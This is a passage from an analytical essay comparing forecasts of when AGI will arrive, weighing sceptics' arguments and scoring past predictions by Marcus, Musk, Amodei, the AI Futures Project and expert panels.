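The most carefully specified of these forecasts comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a three-year project described in Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*. LEAP regularly questions AI scientists, people in industry, economists and policy researchers, as well as superforecasters, people with unusually good records at predicting geopolitical events. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the answers from a round between 20 April and 11 May. AGI here means a commercially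 available system that beats the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

The panellists estimated the chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists and, if so, in what year. The median expert gave an 80% chance and the year 2050, while superforecasters gave 80% and 2047.

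People often quote the 2050 date without its condition. Taking the condition into account gives

P(AGI by 2050) = 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4

so the experts' answers imply a 40% chance by 2050. For an even chance overall, the conditional probability has to reach 0.5/0.8, or 62.5%. The experts put it at 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, and a straight line between those points reaches 62.5% in about 2057. This is only approximate, because it combines medians from separate questions. The same arithmetic gives a 20% chance by 2039, which is hardly negligible for anyone planning a career or a power station.

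The research group AI Impacts has surveyed authors at leading AI conferences since 2016. It published its fourth round in September 2026, using answers collected in December 2024. The survey covers "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people. The forecast was a 50% chance of this by 2042, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report.

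In a more recent but much smaller survey, the publication Cybernews questioned 103 researchers between 1 and 9 October 2026, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026). Of these, 22.3% thought AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% within three to five years. The middle respondent was therefore in the three-to-five-year group.

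Metaculus, a website that combines forecasts from volunteers, runs two well-known questions about AGI. The table shows their forecast dates from the site's list of questions on 26 July 2026. It also includes the AI Futures Project's November forecast for contrast.

| Forecast, with date of answers | Target and conditions | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts (April–May 2026) | Beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation; assumes most of the panel agrees AGI exists before 2100 | 2050 |
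| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters (April–May 2026) | Same | 2047 |
| AI Impacts, in Portfolio (December 2024) | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2042 |
| AI Impacts, in Portfolio (December 2024) | Every occupation can be automated | 2098 |
| Cybernews, in Playtech (October 2026) | Matches a well-trained person on a wide range of intellectual tasks, including ones it wasn't trained for | 2029–2031 |
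| Metaculus (July 2026) | "Weakly general AI": one system passes four set tests | August 2028 |
| Metaculus (July 2026) | "First general AI system": harder tests, including a robotic one | October 2032 |
| Lifland and colleagues (November 2026) | Superhuman AI Researcher; assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown | 2027 |

Lifland and colleagues extend several trends and then apply their own judgement, without surveying anyone. Extending employees' reports of their own speed-up gives mid-2028, and extending Anthropic's record of how much research Claude leads gives late 2027. Their full model, restricted to runs that match METR's estimate of the current acceleration, gives February 2027.

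### How much of the spread comes from definitions?

Metaculus's "weakly general AI" has to convince judges in a typed conversation that it is human, work out what ambiguous pronouns refer to, do well on the SAT's maths section and learn to explore an old Atari game. Such a system could be built without putting anyone out of work. The Forecasting Research Institute's AGI has to outdo strong professionals in every desk job. A system that surpassed nearly all lawyers, accountants and programmers but was a mediocre therapist wouldn't count, and neither would one that cost six times as much as the people it replaced. Because the targets are so different, forecasters could agree completely about AI progress and still give dates 22 years apart.

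But Metaculus's harder question requires a robot to assemble a model car, a physical skill that the institute's definition leaves out, and its date is still 18 years before the experts' 2050. Some of that gap may exist because passing a handful of tests is easier than doing every occupation, and some probably comes from differences between the people forecasting. Sarma and colleagues find that definitions explain only part of the disagreement, and that people with similar training who work in the same organisation and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions.

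The AI Futures Project's Top-Expert-Dominating AI is a better comparison for the institute's AGI, because matching top experts at nearly everything is about as hard as beating the 90th percentile in every desk job. Yet the project's forecasters give it a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. The institute's cost limit and required panel vote could add a few years, but hardly two decades. METR's report on Anthropic, which came out between the two forecasts, may explain some of the gap, and the rest is a disagreement about how fast AI will improve.

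### The slowdown that experts seem to expect

The institute also asked about METR's time horizon, and the answers suggest that the disagreement is mostly about progress after 2026. When the survey opened, the best 80% horizon was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, which is one doubling every seven months, METR's long-run pace. But the median expert didn't expect an eight-hour horizon until 2030.

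Going from 3.4 hours to eight takes log₂(8/3.4), or about 1.2 doublings. Over the three to four years from the end of 2026, that means one doubling every 29 to 39 months. At the long-run pace of one doubling every seven months, eight hours would arrive around September 2027. Together, the experts' answers imply that progress will slow to a quarter of that pace or less almost as soon as 2026 ends. Superforecasters expected eight hours by 2028, which implies a much milder slowdown.

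A sharp slowdown is possible, and Toby Ord expects gains to slow from 2027. But the panellists answered separate questions, and many may not have checked whether their answers were consistent. If so, the later dates reflect general caution about AI more than any particular view of what will stop its progress.

The experts still expect AI to be important in the meantime. On average, they gave it a 35% chance of mattering as much as electricity by 2040, and another 35% chance of mattering more. Someone can hold both views if they think AI will transform a great deal of work long before it surpasses good professionals in every occupation.

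### Wrong architecture

Some individual sceptics give a reason instead of a survey answer. Yann LeCun, who shared computing's Turing Award for his work on deep learning, thinks language models are the wrong kind of system. In his view, human-level AI needs an internal model of how the physical world behaves, learned from something richer than text, such as video. He still held this view in September 2026, when the French business publication Alliancy quoted him calling language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence.

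LeCun has also argued that writing one token at a time makes errors pile up, as they can in a long Tower of Hanoi solution. His argument assumes that a model can't recover from a mistake, but reasoning models sometimes notice a mistake and go back, and the voting system Meyerson's team built for that puzzle also caught mistakes. His claim about world models is harder to dismiss, because AI is still far worse at physical tasks than at software. That claim matters much more for forecasts of robots or of AI that can do every job than for forecasts of automated AI research.

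LeCun objects to one route to AGI, and even if he is right, AGI could still come soon by another. In the Cybernews survey, 52.4% of researchers said AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough, while 66% said it exists already or will within five years. Those shares total 118.4%, so at least 18% of respondents must have given both answers, presumably because they expect the breakthrough soon.

### No learning on the job

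The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued in a June 2025 post that models can't learn on the job as people do. A new employee is often of little use on the first day but becomes valuable over months of correction and practice, whereas a model starts each conversation much as it started the last one. Patel gave even odds that AI would learn on the job as easily as a person does by 2032.

Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains why this is hard. A network stores many pieces of knowledge in the same weights, so changing them to store something new can erase something old, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. People mostly avoid this because the hippocampus stores new memories quickly and keeps them fairly separate, while the rest of the cortex absorbs them gradually. Developers instead train a model in large batches before release, and telling it in a chat that it did well doesn't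 change its weights.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, agreed with Patel that this is a major obstacle. Dario Amodei said in August 2025 that the problem might be easier than it looks, and his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026.

A model may not need to change its weights to benefit from experience, because the software around it can save notes and load them later. OpenAI's tools for managing working memory helped GPT-6 Astra on the games in ARC-AGI-3. But those games are far shorter than a job, and notes are a poor substitute for skills that people find hard to put into words.

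Patel no longer belongs among the sceptics. Mowshowitz reports that after METR's assessment of Anthropic in November 2026, Patel expected superintelligence by 2030. He had previously given 2032 as the date for a lesser milestone, AI that learns on the job.

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, gave a longer list of missing abilities in an interview with Patel in October 2025. It included learning on the job, and he thought fixing everything on it would take about a decade. Two months later he tried the newest coding agents and wrote that his profession was being "dramatically refactored", according to a secondhand account by the blogger Twyman in *Daily AI Report from D.C*. He had changed his mind about programming, but this doesn't show that he dropped his ten-year estimate, since the other abilities on his list could still take years.

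### Too many missing abilities

Ege Erdil, a former Epoch AI researcher, reached an even later date by similar reasoning. In an April 2025 interview, also with Patel, he and Tamay Besiroglu argued that AGI was about 30 years away. AI had gained a few major abilities in the previous decade, such as playing games, using language and reasoning, and each had required an enormous increase in computing power. Erdil thought that replacing remote workers would take several more such abilities, and that computing power couldn't keep growing as fast for much longer. He isn't hostile to the technology, and has since co-founded Mechanize, a company whose stated aim is to automate work.

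The Remote Labor Index partly supports Erdil's view, because the best agent in July 2026 still failed most freelance projects and often lacked basic skills in design software. But the odds of success had risen about sevenfold in nine months, faster than expected if each missing skill took years to acquire. Erdil also gave his date in spring 2025, before nearly all the evidence that AI speeds up AI research appeared. That evidence is especially relevant to his argument because automated researchers could find the missing abilities sooner than people would.

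### A chance below one in a thousand

The most confident sceptical forecast is a post on the Effective Altruism Forum from October 2025. Its author puts the chance of AGI within seven years at well below 0.1%, less than the chance of a Green Party candidate winning the American presidency. The author defines AGI as a system that learns from as few examples as a person does and matches people in reliability, adaptability and originality. The author argues that language models can't meet this standard, so someone will have to discover a new kind of AI, and that even if this happened soon, seven years wouldn't be enough to turn it into a working AGI.

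A reader commented that someone in 2018 would have thought it absurd that an approach described in one or two papers would, within seven years, produce systems that pass doctoral exams and solve olympiad problems. The reader added that the next approach would start with far more computing power and better software tools than language models had. The author replied that seven years of work on language models still hadn't produced AGI, so their history was no evidence that seven years is enough. That is a fair objection to the example, but it falls far short of justifying a chance below one in a thousand.

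The estimate of a less than 0.1% chance of AGI by 2032 is also hard to reconcile with the author's stated confidence in it, "upwards of 95%". Suppose the author is 95% sure of the estimate, and that if it is wrong, the true chance is 10%. That possibility alone contributes 0.05 × 0.10, or 0.5%, five times the stated maximum. To defend a figure below 0.1%, the author would have to be almost certain about the argument as well as the conclusion.

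Some of the evidence is also out of date. The post cites METR's finding of a 19% slowdown, which METR no longer treats as a guide to current tools, and predicts no rapid improvement on agent tasks. Later results have done least to weaken the claim that a new kind of AI is needed, since nobody has shown that a language model can learn from as little experience as a person.

Naam makes the most up-to-date objection to short timelines, but he doesn't give a date of his own. His November 2026 article relies on internal data from OpenAI and Google and uses little from Anthropic, which hasn't published figures of the same quality. METR's finding that the pace has doubled concerns only Anthropic. Naam and METR could therefore both be right if Anthropic has pulled ahead of the other two companies, or if its models are improving faster on tests than in real work.

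### Answers that change with the wording

The AI Impacts survey is the clearest example of why to be wary of dates people give when asked for a forecast. Its respondents expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2042, but didn't expect every occupation to be automated until 2098, 56 years later. Occupations are made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation, and the second date should be no later than the first. Portfolio reports that the researchers who ran the survey aren't sure why the dates differ this way.

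Sarma and colleagues read the later date as including the time it takes to deploy the machines, but Portfolio describes the question as asking when occupations could be automated, which shouldn't depend on deployment. Perhaps a list of occupations makes people think of specific jobs, such as surgeon or judge, in a way that "every task" does not. The wording moved the answer by more years than remain until 2050, the experts' date. Sarma and colleagues add that even when the definition is the same, the framing of a question can shift dates by 10 to 15 years.

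To turn the answers into one date, researchers must choose how to fit a curve to each respondent's three pairs of years and probabilities, and how to combine the curves (Adamczewski, 2024, *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*). Suppose one respondent is sure that AGI will arrive between 2027 and 2037, and another is sure it will arrive between 2060 and 2160, with every year in each range equally likely. The midpoint between their median dates is 2071, but if we average their probabilities, the chance reaches 50% in 2037.

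LEAP has had trouble with wording too. In an early round, the institute described slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030 and asked what percentage of the panel would later choose each description. It then reported the answers as probabilities. The blogger titotal points out in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* that these are different things. A forecaster might answer 25% for rapid progress because they see a 25% chance of progress so fast that everyone calls it rapid, or because they are certain that progress will be borderline and a quarter of the panel will call it rapid. The institute corrected its report but said the main findings stood.

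The AGI question avoids this mistake, because either most of the panel agrees that AGI exists or it doesn't. But answering it means predicting future opinion, and more than a fifth of the researchers in the Cybernews survey think AGI is already here. The institute also defines AGI inconsistently. A footnote to the same results describes the target as beating top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. This sets a higher human standard than the main text but requires the AI to cover less of the work.

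### Old answers and moving dates

AI Impacts' respondents answered two months before Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the first model in METR's January table with a horizon of an hour. Only about 10% of the invited researchers replied, and staff at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented because those companies now publish less at the conferences AI Impacts sampled. LEAP's experts could consider newer models, but they answered before Claude Fable 5 and METR's assessment of Anthropic.

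The survey dates have also moved earlier each time. AI Impacts' 50% date was 2061 in 2016, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024. Superforecasters in a 2022 tournament gave about a 20% chance that AGI would exist by 2050, with the philosopher Nick Bostrom's judgement as the test. Their 2026 answers imply 40% by 2047, though on a different definition. If forecasters could see that they would probably move their dates earlier at the next revision, they should already have moved them some of the way. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, finds that superforecasters underestimated AI progress by more than AI experts did.

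Forecasters with short timelines also revise their dates a lot, but in both directions. By January 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo had pushed his own date back to "around 2030", and his group's new model put superintelligence in 2034, according to The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’*. Ten months later the whole group expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. Some of these changes rest on impressions. In April, Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the 80% time horizon an Automated Coder would need from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him, according to AI Futures Project. At his four-month doubling time, that alone brings the date forward by about six months.

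A single median also hides how much the experts disagree. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts came from differences between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. Forecasts can therefore differ greatly from one expert to another, and each expert considers a wide range of dates plausible.

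### What would change a sceptic's mind?

Few sceptics say in advance what evidence would make them bring their dates forward. One who did wrote in an April 2025 discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum that a high score on ARC-AGI-2 would show incremental progress towards AGI, and that several years without one would show slow progress. The writer added that even a score of 100% would not show that a system was AGI. OpenAI reported a score of 95% about 17 months later, but a sceptic who reasons this way can accept that result and barely change their forecast. Another participant in the discussion offered to bet up to $10,000 against short timelines, which gives a sceptic a financial reason to be accurate.

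Sarma and colleagues suggest two developments that should make anyone with a longer timeline reconsider. One is AI completing several-week software projects on its own, which METR's tasks are too short to show. The other is AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. Anthropic's index had Claude leading 26% of the company's research in August 2026 under human supervision, but Sarma and colleagues don't say how much supervision "substantially automated" would allow.

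## Whose predictions have held up so far?

The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert and the AI Futures Project disagree by about two decades over when AI will outdo top professionals, which makes each side's record of earlier predictions relevant. In *Superhuman AGI is not nigh*, Marcus claims that nearly all of his predictions since 2001 about the limits of neural networks have held true. Benjamin Todd reviewed past forecasts of AI and concluded that almost everyone had expected too little progress.

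A fair comparison should count only predictions with a specific outcome and deadline, and mark each one right, wrong or open. This excludes some of the most famous claims, such as "Deep learning is hitting a wall" and "AGI is near", because there is no date by which they could be proved wrong.

### Marcus on what AI can do

In Todd's account, Marcus published lists of problems that GPT-2 and then GPT-3 couldn't solve, and later models solved them. The lists described what existing models got wrong, so they aren't quite failed predictions about later ones. But Marcus attributed the mistakes to a weakness that he thought scaling wouldn't remove, and these particular mistakes went away within a few years. That is a reason to be careful about treating his newer lists as evidence of lasting limits.

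In summer 2025 he drafted a list of weaknesses and called it absurd to expect fixes for all of them within 24 to 36 months, so the claim stays open until mid-2028. It is an easy claim to get right, because a single surviving weakness, such as making illegal chess moves, would make it true.

Marcus's 2022 essay about the wall can't count for or against him, because it gave no date or measure of progress. In Fortune (2025), he recalled that prominent people in AI had mocked it. Yann LeCun joked that cars with AI driver assistance weren't hitting walls either, and OpenAI's Sam Altman wished for "the confidence of a mediocre deep learning skeptic". If the essay meant that AI would soon stop improving, it was badly wrong. Marcus says it was about the limits of pure scaling, which is a fair reading because it also argued for hybrid systems. Read that way, it has held up better, since companies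 now rely on reinforcement learning, longer thinking time and tools as well as on size.

His best-known verdict on GPT-5 isn't a prediction either, because he gave it after the model's release. In Lichtenberg (2025), *'It's almost tragic'*, he calls GPT-5 "underwhelming" and not the leap that people had expected. METR's measurements are consistent with that description but don't suggest that progress stalled. GPT-5's time horizon was 1.8 times that of o3, released about four months earlier, which is roughly the usual rate of growth.

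Marcus's clearest numerical forecast is from May 2026, when he had a "strong intuition" that Claude Mythos would score under 20%, and perhaps under 10%, on the Remote Labor Index. The related model Claude Fable 5 scored 15.8% in July. If Fable 5 is a fair stand-in for Mythos, he was right about the 20%, but his more tentative figure of 10% was too low. The 20% was a cautious figure, more than four times the best score from earlier rounds of testing, 4.17%.

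Marcus had been less careful with the same index in January. In *Let's be honest, Generative AI isn't going all that well*, he cited its figure of about 2.5% as a sign that AI still added little measurable value, and described it as the share of jobs AI could do. The index counts freelance projects rather than jobs, and its top score was six times as high six months later.

### Bets on AGI

Bets are easier to score than essays because both sides have to agree in advance on a test and a deadline. Elon Musk said in 2022 that he would be surprised not to see AGI by 2029. Wadhwa and Marcus (2022) offered him a wager on it in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong*. Musk's prediction is still open.

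Musk later guessed that AI "smarter than any one human" would arrive around the end of 2025. Marcus offered another bet, which an investor proposed raising to $10 million, but Musk didn't take it, as Marcus recounts in *$10 million says we won't see human-superior AGI*. Musk would have lost on any ordinary reading of his prediction. The strongest agent released by the deadline failed more than 96% of the projects on the Remote Labor Index, all of which had been completed by human freelancers.

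But Musk gave no test for "smarter", so a determined defender could look for one that AI had passed. Quattrociocchi and colleagues complain that some people now define AGI economically, as the ability to do a large share of useful work, while others equate it with high benchmark scores. Anyone who can choose the definition afterwards can call almost any forecast of AGI a success.

The bet between Marcus and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, avoids this problem. In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, they agreed on ten tasks and a panel of judges. If AI can do at least eight of the tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. If it can't, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses.

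At those odds, Brundage should expect to lose money unless his chance of winning is above

20,000 / (20,000 + 2,000) ≈ 91%

while Marcus needs only a 9% chance. A win for Marcus would therefore count heavily against anyone as confident as Brundage, but only slightly against someone who thought the chances were even. In a January 2025 copy of Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*, forecasters gave Marcus an 83% chance. That figure is from before almost all the progress described in earlier sections. The same page gave 96% to a weaker claim, that AI would manage more than two of the achievements Marcus had proposed before 2030.

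Sceptics set the terms of an older bet against people with short timelines. In 2022 Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu, later Ege Erdil's partner in the 30-year forecast, published *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*. They would win if no more than one of their milestones was met by the end of 2025, according to *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, a Manifold prediction market on the outcome. The milestones included scoring over 80% on every subject in MMLU (a broad test of knowledge), winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and building a robot that could reliably wash dishes and put them away.

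Barnett conceded the bet in March 2023, almost three years early, because he expected to lose. AI did reach gold-medal level at the Olympiad before the deadline. It seems to have done worse at housework, based on Kwa's two-minute time horizon for making coffee.

### Marcus on an AI bubble

Marcus has also been predicting financial trouble since August 2023, when he asked whether generative AI would turn out to be a dud. In *The great Generative AI unraveling*, Marcus (2026) looks back on his warnings that OpenAI would lose its lead, that no company would have a lasting technical advantage, and that price wars would keep profits low. Three years later, OpenAI has rivals at its own level and companies compete on price. These were good predictions, although none had a deadline. He admits that high valuations "persisted a *lot* longer than I expected".

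How early he was depends on which remark we count from. In August 2025 he told Lichtenberg that "we are off the cliff" and that people were finally noticing. The boom peaked in early October 2026, according to *Is the AI bubble deflating, or bursting?* (2026), a market column published on 1 December. As a statement about the whole market, his remark was more than 13 months early.

Marcus was more accurate about a single company, Oracle. In September 2025 he called the excitement over its deal with OpenAI "peak bubble". Marcus (2026) reports in *Game over, man?* that Oracle's shares had fallen about 61% since then, and by 1 December they were 70% below their peak.

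That post, from 16 November, declares that the bubble has finally popped. Marcus expected Anthropic to have trouble selling shares three days later, during what looked like a crash. He had thought the company would be lucky to get a valuation of $1.5 trillion. It got about that, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). The listing was the largest in history. Anthropic sold its shares at $83, above the planned range of $70 to $78, and the price ended the first day 17% higher.

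But Marcus (2026), in *It doesn't look Anthropic's IPO is going to save the tech industry*, was right about the rest of that week. The whole market fell sharply the next day, and the Nasdaq, an index with many technology companies, lost 10% over the week, according to NPR's *The AI boom had a really bad week* (2026). The market rebounded strongly a week later, and NDTV Profit's *S&P 500 Has Best Week Since April 2025 On AI Rally* notes that Anthropic's shares had climbed back above $83. EconoTimes' *AI Revenue Questions Accompany Nearly 2% Nasdaq Composite Drop* (2026) reports that shares in Nvidia, which makes most of the industry's chips, fell by more than 7% on 4 December.

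It is therefore still unclear whether the bubble has burst. By 1 December the broad S&P 500 index hadn't fallen 20% from its peak, the usual definition of a bear market. The column also describes a study of about 796,000 articles from *The Economist* over 170 years. On average, the articles implied a 20% chance of a market collapse within six months, but collapses followed only about 5.7% of the time. Someone who keeps warning of a crash will usually be wrong about the timing. But the study also found that technology shares tend to do badly after unusually intense warnings, which gives Marcus some support.

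Even if the bubble has burst, the reason may not be the one Marcus gave in 2023. Nvidia had just replaced its chief executive, Jensen Huang, with an interim successor, and investors expected her to spend less on financing the company's own customers. Marcus himself also cites the result of the American midterm elections.

The case that AI companies can't make money is harder to judge. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's revenue rose 1,300% to $16.3 billion, and it reported an adjusted operating income of $1.6 billion. In *Just say no to Anthropic's IPO*, Marcus (2026) replies that the company has never made a profit, except perhaps in one heavily subsidised quarter, and has nearly $900 billion in future liabilities. Both accounts may be accurate, because adjusted operating income leaves out some costs. But the revenue is hard to reconcile with the claim that AI is a dud. In August 2025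 Marcus estimated that the whole sector took in roughly $25 billion a year, and Anthropic alone now takes in more than that.

A fall in share prices is also weak evidence about what AI can do. Bret Taylor, OpenAI's chairman, told The Business Times that the industry is in a bubble but is also "delivering real economic value" (*Anthropic IPO signals AI market maturity, but investment bubble poses risks*). He compared it to the dotcom boom, in which many companies collapsed but Amazon became a giant. A crash would delay AGI mainly by leaving developers less money for computing power.

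In *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, Remmelt and Marcus (not Gary Marcus) bet on the revenue of three prominent companies rather than on share prices. One of their criteria is for Nvidia's data-centre revenue to fall below $8.5 billion in any quarter up to the end of 2026. Remmelt gave himself about a 25% chance of winning, and Marcus gave him 4%. Nvidia's shares were nearly 40% below their peak on 1 December, but that doesn't count towards the criterion, and its revenue was still growing strongly.

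### *AI 2027* and other fast forecasts

The AI Futures Project grades its own predictions, which few forecasters on either side do. In February 2026 it found that AI had advanced in 2025 at about 65% of the pace in *AI 2027*, and it later put the figure nearer 75%. For example, the scenario forecast a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best score was still 80.9% in early 2026. The benchmark's faulty tasks made this forecast harder to meet than it looked, because a model that never guessed hidden requirements could not quite reach 85%.

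The scenario reaches superintelligence by the end of 2027, 33 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, this would take about 51 months (33/0.65) and happen in mid-2029. At 75%, it would take 44 months and happen at the end of 2028. This conversion is rough because the scenario expects progress to accelerate, nearly all of it after 2025. The early part mostly extends existing trends, so its being close to correct is weak evidence about the rest.

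The group's forecasting model did much worse in places, and by mid-2026 METR's measurements had ruled out one of its superexponential curves. The group also moved its dates, making them later during 2025 and earlier during 2026. Changing a forecast when the evidence changes is good practice, but someone who has named both 2027 and 2030 is likely to have been close to the truth at some point. A fair score would therefore count every dated forecast, including abandoned ones.

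Other people who expected fast progress have made bolder claims and missed by more. Herbert Simon's 20-year deadline passed in 1985. In March 2025 Dario Amodei said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Fourteen months later Anthropic, which probably uses AI more heavily than most companies, put the figure for its own code at more than 80%. OpenAI, by contrast, reported that it met its target of having an automated research intern by September 2026, but it both defined the goal and judged the result.

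### Panels that expected too little

Panels avoid some of these problems because the organisers record the question, the deadline and everyone's answer. The Forecasting Research Institute has concluded that its median expert substantially underestimates progress on benchmarks. One of its examples is LiveCodeBench Pro, a competitive programming test on which AI did better than the median expert had forecast.

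The median expert's forecast of a 3.4-hour horizon at 80% success by the end of 2026 may also prove too low. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a measurement for Claude Mythos Preview that already showed about nine-tenths of the growth expected by December, counted in doublings. The forecast is still unresolved, and METR may never be able to resolve it because its task suite is nearly saturated.

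Experts have overestimated AI's usefulness, most clearly in METR's 2025 trial, where they expected AI to save developers a lot of time but it slowed them down. The experts had to predict how AI would affect people's work on their own projects, which benchmarks don't measure.

### Do the two sides make different mistakes?

The table puts predictions about tests first and those about effects in the world last.

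| Prediction | Mostly about | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| Barnett and Besiroglu, 2022: no more than one milestone by the end of 2025 | Tests | Wrong, too low |
| *AI 2027*: 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 | Tests | Wrong, too high |
| Institute's median expert, spring 2026: 80% horizon of 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 | Tests | Open, nearly reached in May |
| Musk: AI smarter than any one human by about the end of 2025 | General ability | Wrong, too high |
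| Marcus, summer 2025: not every listed weakness fixed within 36 months | General ability | Open |
| Marcus against Brundage: AI does fewer than eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027 | General ability | Open |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026: Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 | AI research | Open |
| Marcus, May 2026: Mythos under 20% on the Remote Labor Index | Paid work | Right, judging by Fable 5 |
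| Amodei, March 2025: AI writes 90% of code within six months | Effects in the world | Wrong, too high |
| Outside experts, 2025: AI saves developers 38% to 39% of their time | Effects in the world | Wrong, too high |
| Marcus, August 2025: AI investment is already "off the cliff" | Effects in the world | Wrong, too early |

Sceptics have mostly been wrong by underestimating how well AI would soon do in tests, and the panels made the same mistake. Enthusiasts have been wrong most clearly about AI's effects in the world. We would expect this pattern if developers can train AI for tests much faster than people can put it to use.

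There are exceptions on both sides. *AI 2027* was too optimistic about tests as well, though its error was small compared with that of people who predicted large time savings where METR found a loss. Marcus misjudged a real-world effect when he underestimated how long investors would keep paying high prices for AI companies. The sample is also small and over-represents people famous for a striking success or failure.

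The record so far is weak evidence about AGI itself, partly because a forecast of "not yet" is right every year until the last. Suppose an enthusiast had given AGI a 5% chance of arriving by the end of 2025, and a sceptic had given it 0.1%. It didn't arrive, and the sceptic had given that outcome a slightly higher probability. The ratio of the two probabilities is

0.999 / 0.95 ≈ 1.05

so the result should barely change anyone's view of who is the better forecaster. It counts for much more against Musk, who thought AI would probably surpass any one human by then.

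The end of 2027 will be a better test, because the forecasts for that date are further apart. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project give Top-Expert-Dominating AI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. If it doesn't arrive, someone who gave it a 1% chance will have assigned about twice as much probability to the correct outcome as someone who gave it 50% (0.99/0.50). If it does arrive, the person who said 50% will have assigned 50 times as much.
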